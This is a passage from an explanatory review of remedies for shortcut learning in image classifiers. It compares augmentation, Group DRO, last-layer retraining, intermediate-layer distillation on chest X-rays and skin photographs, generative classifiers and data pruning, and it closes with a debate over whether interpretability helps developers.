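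The fall in accuracy on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right, fits this explanation, but the explanation is incomplete. A model that always rejected the most likely answer would fail most ordinary questions, and Qwen still answered 67.2% of them correctly. Adding ordinary questions to the training data kept much of the gain and cut the fall by about half. A better control would be to fine-tune on the generated pictures without the misleading cue, which the researchers had already made, to show how much of the gain comes from practice with the questions and the style of picture.

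The held-out, "unseen" correlations were also mostly new examples of familiar kinds, because about 70% of the correlations involve either objects that commonly appear together or one object that dominates the picture. Nothing in the test resembles a compression trace or the marks a particular scanner leaves on its images.

These results can be reconciled with the CIFAR experiment. In that experiment, four shortcuts that the augmentation didn't cover kept predicting the label throughout training, and the network learned to rely on them more. In Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the held-out cues didn't systematically predict the correct answer, so the models could lose a general preference for the obvious answer. A hospital that augments its own X-rays is closer to the CIFAR case, because any shortcut it fails to cover remains in every training image.

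### Quantity and coverage

Yang and colleagues' comparison also separates the effect of the number of images from the effect of their content. Training on a set of ordinary questions as large as the set of generated pictures left Qwen's accuracy on misleading cues unchanged. When the researchers replaced ordinary questions with misleading ones in a training set of fixed size, accuracy on unseen correlations rose with the share of misleading questions. More images also helped when they had the right content. The generated set covered the same correlations as the original photographs with ten times as many pictures, and it produced a much larger gain.

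Alavi found a similar result with bird photographs. Training with edits that covered the background and the watermark gave 98.2% worst-group accuracy. With the same training budget, edits drawn at random from a library that also included irrelevant changes and birds of the wrong class reached only 76.3%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore check that each edit changes the suspected cue and leaves the object intact before making more edits.

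## Direct comparisons of the remedies

The UrbanCars experiments compared augmentations with group-label methods on the same two shortcuts. Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE, which uses a diagnosis to choose its image edits, with five other repairs. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) compared augmentations, group-based methods and a new training method on medical images. None of these studies tests interpretability, OOD testing and augmentation against each other.

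In these studies, OOD testing only measures how well the other remedies worked, since it can't remove a shortcut. A comparison of all three would have to measure how well each one detects shortcuts. Researchers could, for example, give one team attribution maps of a faulty model, another team shifted test images and a third team the means to retrain the model on altered images, then count how many people in each team find the shortcut.

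### Noise and squares in medical images

Boland and colleagues trained networks to find collapsed lungs in 2,914 chest X-rays and to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in 1,120 photographs. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: random noise over the whole picture, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square whose place varied. The noise imitates the traces of a scanner, and the squares imitate hospital tags and medical devices. In the test images, the shortcut was equally common in both classes. The researchers measured reliance on it as

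detection gap = difference between the share of sick patients detected with the shortcut and the share detected without it

A model with a gap of 1 detects every sick patient whose image has the square and none of the others.

The new method is a form of *knowledge distillation*, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. Here the teacher had trained on a fifth of the images, without any planted shortcut, and the student trained on the rest. The table gives the detection gaps when the shortcut's prevalence was 95%. JTT infers groups from the errors of a partly trained network.

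| Training method | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Cutout | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Rotations and flips | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
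| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Distillation | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standard training on clean images | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Distillation had the smallest gap of the seven remedies in every column. CutMix did fairly well on the squares but failed on the noise, probably because noise still predicts the mixed label, whereas a small square may fall outside the pasted patch. Similarly, CutMix had helped with the pasted object in UrbanCars but not with the background.

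Rotations and flips gave less consistent results, which seemed to depend on the images. When the fixed square matched the label in every training image, these augmentations cut the gap to 0.16 on skin lesions but left it at 0.98 on X-rays.

The last row shows that shortcuts aren't the only cause of the gap. A network trained without the planted noise still had a gap of 0.41 on noisy skin photographs, presumably because noise destroys fine texture that helps with the diagnosis. The student's gap was smaller, at 0.08, perhaps because training on noisy images had made it less sensitive to noise.

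Distillation's lead over the other methods also shrinks when the correlation is weaker. At a prevalence of 75%, CutMix matched distillation on X-rays with the moving square, and Group DRO matched it on skin photographs with the moving square, both with gaps of about 0.06. Distillation kept a clear lead on noisy skin photographs, with a gap of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for standard training.

The comparison favours distillation in two ways. Boland and colleagues ran the other methods with their developers' recommended settings and didn't tune them for these images. Only distillation used images known to be free of the shortcut. Retraining just the last layer could have used the same images, but the trial included neither that method nor any repair based on explanations.

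### What a test at another hospital missed

Boland and colleagues tested their networks on three sets of images: some in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes, clean images, and images from another source (for the X-rays, a different medical institution). The next table shows how much lower the AUROC was on each set after standard training on images in which the shortcut always matched the label than after training the same network on clean images.

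| Planted shortcut | Lost with the shortcut balanced | Lost on clean images | Lost on images from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, noise | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| X-ray, fixed square | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| X-ray, moving square | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Skin, noise | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Skin, moving square | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The moving square in X-rays is the most worrying case. The network relied on it almost completely, with a detection gap of 0.99, but its AUROC at the other institution was 0.69, not far below the clean network's 0.74. A developer could easily blame a loss of that size on different patients or scanners. The loss was small because no X-ray there had a planted square, so the network used what it had learned about collapsed lungs. The test therefore didn't measure how the network would classify a healthy patient's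 X-ray with a square on it. Adding squares to the original test images revealed a loss four times as large, but only a developer who already suspected squares would add them.

The noise in X-rays had the opposite result, and the largest loss was at the other institution. That network's AUROC on clean images was 0.49, so it had apparently learned almost nothing it could use without the noise. The skin results from the other source are less certain because that test set has only 138 images.

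### What the teacher contributes

To guide the student before its final layer, Boland and colleagues attached *probes* to the intermediate layers of both networks. A probe is a small linear classifier that predicts the disease from what the network has computed so far. In networks trained with the planted noise, the probes were already overconfident in the earliest layers. With the squares, most of the overconfidence appeared later. The student's training therefore minimises

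loss = error on the labels + Σᵢ αᵢ D(student's prediction at layer i, teacher's prediction at layer i)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more, and αᵢ is the weight of layer i. The sum rises if noise makes the student assign a high probability to one diagnosis at an early layer where the teacher's probabilities are still spread across several.

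Imitating only the teacher's final output was much less effective. With the fixed square in X-rays, it left a detection gap of 0.66, compared with 0.08 when the student also imitated five intermediate layers. Imitating all 17 layers gave similar results to imitating five.

The method's main drawback is that it needs clean images, though it may not need many. A teacher trained on 56 skin photographs considerably reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut. A teacher trained on another institution's X-rays also worked, but needed more images.

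The moving square could appear in 15% of the teacher's images of sick patients without making the student noticeably worse, but the noise and the fixed square made it worse at 5%. Boland and colleagues advise people who curate such images to remove the most easily identified cues first, such as logos and treatment devices. This advice is hard to apply to noise, which a network picks up easily but a person may not see at all.

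One variant, which needed neither a teacher nor clean images, penalised the student for any confident prediction in its intermediate layers. Its gap was smaller than that of the method with a teacher, at 0.35 compared with 0.38 on noisy X-rays and 0.04 compared with 0.07 on noisy skin photographs. But its diagnoses were less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.64 instead of 0.69 on the noisy X-rays. On noisy images, the teacher therefore seems to matter more for keeping the diagnosis accurate than for reducing reliance on the shortcut.

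Boland and colleagues also tested a harder case with computer-generated brain scans. The shortcut was a subtle change of shape, and the validation images had the same correlation as the training images. The student relied on the shortcut less than a network with standard training did, but more than one trained on unbiased scans.

### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO's poor results in the medical trial are surprising, because it has long served as the standard of comparison on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with

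worst-group loss = the maximum, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight and raise the weights of groups with high losses during training. Each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In a simplified example, four groups start at 25% each, η is 0.7, waterbirds on land have a loss of 1, and the other groups have a loss of 0. After one update, the weight of waterbirds on land rises to 40% and the other weights fall to 20% each.

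The results depend heavily on *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 in 2019.

| Training settings | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained until it fits every image | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
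| Best settings from a wide search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With the usual settings, a network fits every training image, so even its worst group has almost no training loss left for Group DRO to reduce. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, standard training and Group DRO both scored 41.1% under these settings. Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting every image. Standard training then fits the small groups poorly, whereas Group DRO still fits them. Untuned Group DRO may have failed in the medical trial because regularisation was too weak, although Boland and colleagues did stop training early.

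In the best settings, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant that they tune. This term allows for small groups, on which classifiers tend to be less accurate for new images than for training images. With the strong penalty, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

They also tried showing the network each group equally often. This reached 88.0% on Waterbirds after a similar search for settings, so most of the improvement over standard training came from knowing the groups rather than from focusing on the worst one. On CelebA, the same balancing reached 83.3%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO and 47.8% for standard training.

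### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network with group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that training the whole network this way may be unnecessary, because a network that relies on the background often also learns to recognise the bird. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on images with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

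| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks in the last two rows recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained on balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, so a misleading background can outweigh a bird that the network has represented correctly.

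Their repair refits only the last layer, using a small set of held-out images with groups of equal size, so that the background no longer predicts the label. This amounts to logistic regression, a simple linear method, and takes minutes even for large ImageNet networks. The repair matched or outperformed the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks. Refitting on the original training images instead worked significantly less well.

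If refitting the last layer is enough, the earlier layers must already contain a usable version of the core feature. The prevalence calibration of the chest-drain models also suggests this, as does the X-ray network that used signs of disease when the squares were missing. But the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they could have learned bird features before they were trained on the biased data.

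Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. A new last layer could recover the harder object with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of images or fewer, all three kinds of object were recoverable. The core feature is thus hardest to recover when the shortcut always matches the label and is much simpler than the core feature.

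Medical images may be another difficult case. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Boland and colleagues' finding that imitating only the teacher's final output did little does not necessarily count against the method, because their student was still training on images in which the shortcut always matched the label. Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer on images in which it did not always match.

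### Group labels in model selection

In the UrbanCars trials, even the methods that train without group labels used them to decide when to stop training, as is common practice. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed methods that need group labels for every training image, for a few, or for none, and noted that all of them use a validation set rich in minority groups to tune for worst-group accuracy. Every method had similar help in the medical trial, because the shortcut was balanced across classes in the X-ray and skin validation sets.

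In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) chose settings without group labels, using accuracy on validation images with the classes weighted equally. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.2%. JTT was only slightly above that at 32.9%, and LfF, another method that infers the difficult images, was below it at 28.9%. These results can't be attributed to model selection alone, because Li and colleagues also trained every network from scratch instead of starting from ImageNet weights, as is usual. Last-layer retraining scored 31.6%, but without group labels it could balance only the classes, not the backgrounds.

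### Generative classifiers

Li and colleagues' own method needs no group labels at any stage. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A *generative classifier* instead estimates how probable the image is given each label, and picks the label y with the highest value of

p(image | y) × p(y)

For photographs, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images given their labels. To classify a bird, they add noise to the photograph and have the model estimate that noise, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". They repeat this with different noise and choose the label with the smaller average error. Learning the background isn't enough to account for the whole image, so the model should learn about the bird too.

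The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite photographs, and accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. The comparison methods are JTT, LfF and last-layer retraining with balanced classes.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best rival | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
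| Satellite photographs (FMoW) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The large gain on Waterbirds may not show that the generative classifier relied less on the shortcut, because it was also more accurate on ordinary images, at 96.8% compared with 88.8% for standard training. When Li and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy against worst-group accuracy, it followed the same trend as the other classifiers on Waterbirds and on the satellite photographs, so it may have done better on both because it was a better classifier overall. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was higher than its ordinary accuracy would predict, which is more direct evidence that it relied less on the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues' standard network, which was pretrained on ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds, so a developer who can use a pretrained network may gain little from the generative classifier.

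Lin and colleagues' proof that images and labels alone can't identify a shortcut also applies to generative classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that their method favours features that agree with the label most consistently and vary least within a class, which helps if the core feature is the more consistent one. In the competition with old and young faces, the printed word always matched the label and probably varied less than the faces, so a generative classifier might well have relied on the word.

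### Pruning difficult training images

Mulchandani and Kim's *data pruning*, also from 2025, removes a small share of the training images before the final training. According to NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, the method ranks images by how difficult they were for a network during training and deletes some of the hardest. In Kim's example, many of the dogs in a set of photographs wear collars. If a dog is hard to make out, a network may have to use the collar to get the label right. Mulchandani and Kim found that a network learns the shortcut mostly from a handful of such images.

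Mulchandani and Kim, who delete difficult images from the training data, report state-of-the-art results and say that their method works even when nobody knows what the shortcut is. JTT does the reverse and shows the network difficult images more often. The two methods seem to suit different data. In a typical dataset like Waterbirds, the difficult images include waterbirds on land, which are the best evidence that the background is unreliable, so deleting them would strengthen the spurious correlation. Mulchandani and Kim concentrate on weaker spurious signals, where the difficult images may be mostly ones with an unclear object. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is may not know which kind of data they have.

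The timing of the deletion also matters, because pruning may not work unless a new network is trained on the remaining images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), the researchers trained networks for 70 passes on data with a planted pattern, removed the images that carried it and continued training for another 70. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. A second method, which estimates the removed images' influence on the network and tries to undo it, did no better.

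### Whether developers need interpretability

None of the methods in the medical trial requires a person to read an explanation. In 2023, a critic of interpretability research in AI safety argued more generally that people can probably achieve the goals of interpretability better without it. The critique was about large systems such as GPT and explicitly excluded the explainability of small models, so it applies only indirectly to most image classifiers. But some of its examples came from vision. Other researchers had found and removed the neurons responsible for a network's bias, and the critic suggested instead adding images of the under-represented people to the training data, generating them if necessary.

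The critic had also organised two hackathons on spurious correlations and strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but nobody did, which the critic admitted was weak evidence. The competition run by EffiSciences shows one reason why. EffiSciences told entrants in the brief that the printed words might mislead a classifier, so they had no shortcut to discover. Entrants could also submit several solutions to a leaderboard, where a classifier that read the words would score about 50% and one that judged faces well would score much higher. The leaderboard was in effect an OOD test, and it supplied the information missing from the training images. The rules also banned labelling images by hand, and one reader asked whether choosing a network's face-related activations by hand would count as labelling.

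Several researchers disagreed with the critique. One replied that the uses of basic research are hard to foresee, and that interpretability offers the best chance of understanding how neural networks work. Another, from an industrial laboratory, favoured applying interpretability to practical tasks such as fixing a model's faults, partly because a wrong explanation would then fail visibly. A third, whose view was closer to the critic's, thought that detailed explanations of a network's parts would have to become far more complete to be useful.

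The critic later became more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that steer a model by changing its activations, but still couldn't name a technique based on a model's internal mechanisms that did better than simpler methods at a practical goal outside toy tasks.

Trials of removing spurious correlations mostly support the critic. Joseph and colleagues' sparse autoencoder raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about two points, whereas Group DRO raised a ResNet-50's by almost 28. The networks differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the gap is large. SPIRE outperformed competing methods and may be a counterexample, but it diagnoses spurious correlations by covering objects, which the critic could fairly call a test of behaviour. Boland and colleagues' method is harder to classify. It needs no human interpretation once training starts, but the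 idea came from using probes to see where in the network each shortcut appeared.

Detection is a better argument for interpretability. Group DRO requires named groups, and Boland and colleagues' teacher requires someone to decide which images are clean. Explanations uncovered the aeroplane padding and the bird feeders, which no one had named as shortcuts beforehand. But in the study where participants didn't know about the planted tag, explanations rarely led them to reject the faulty model. Stojnić and colleagues also found camera traces without explanations, by using recorded settings. A developer with neither a suspected cue nor such records has more reason to try interpretability, though these studies don't show how often it would find a shortcut that a varied set of OOD tests would miss.
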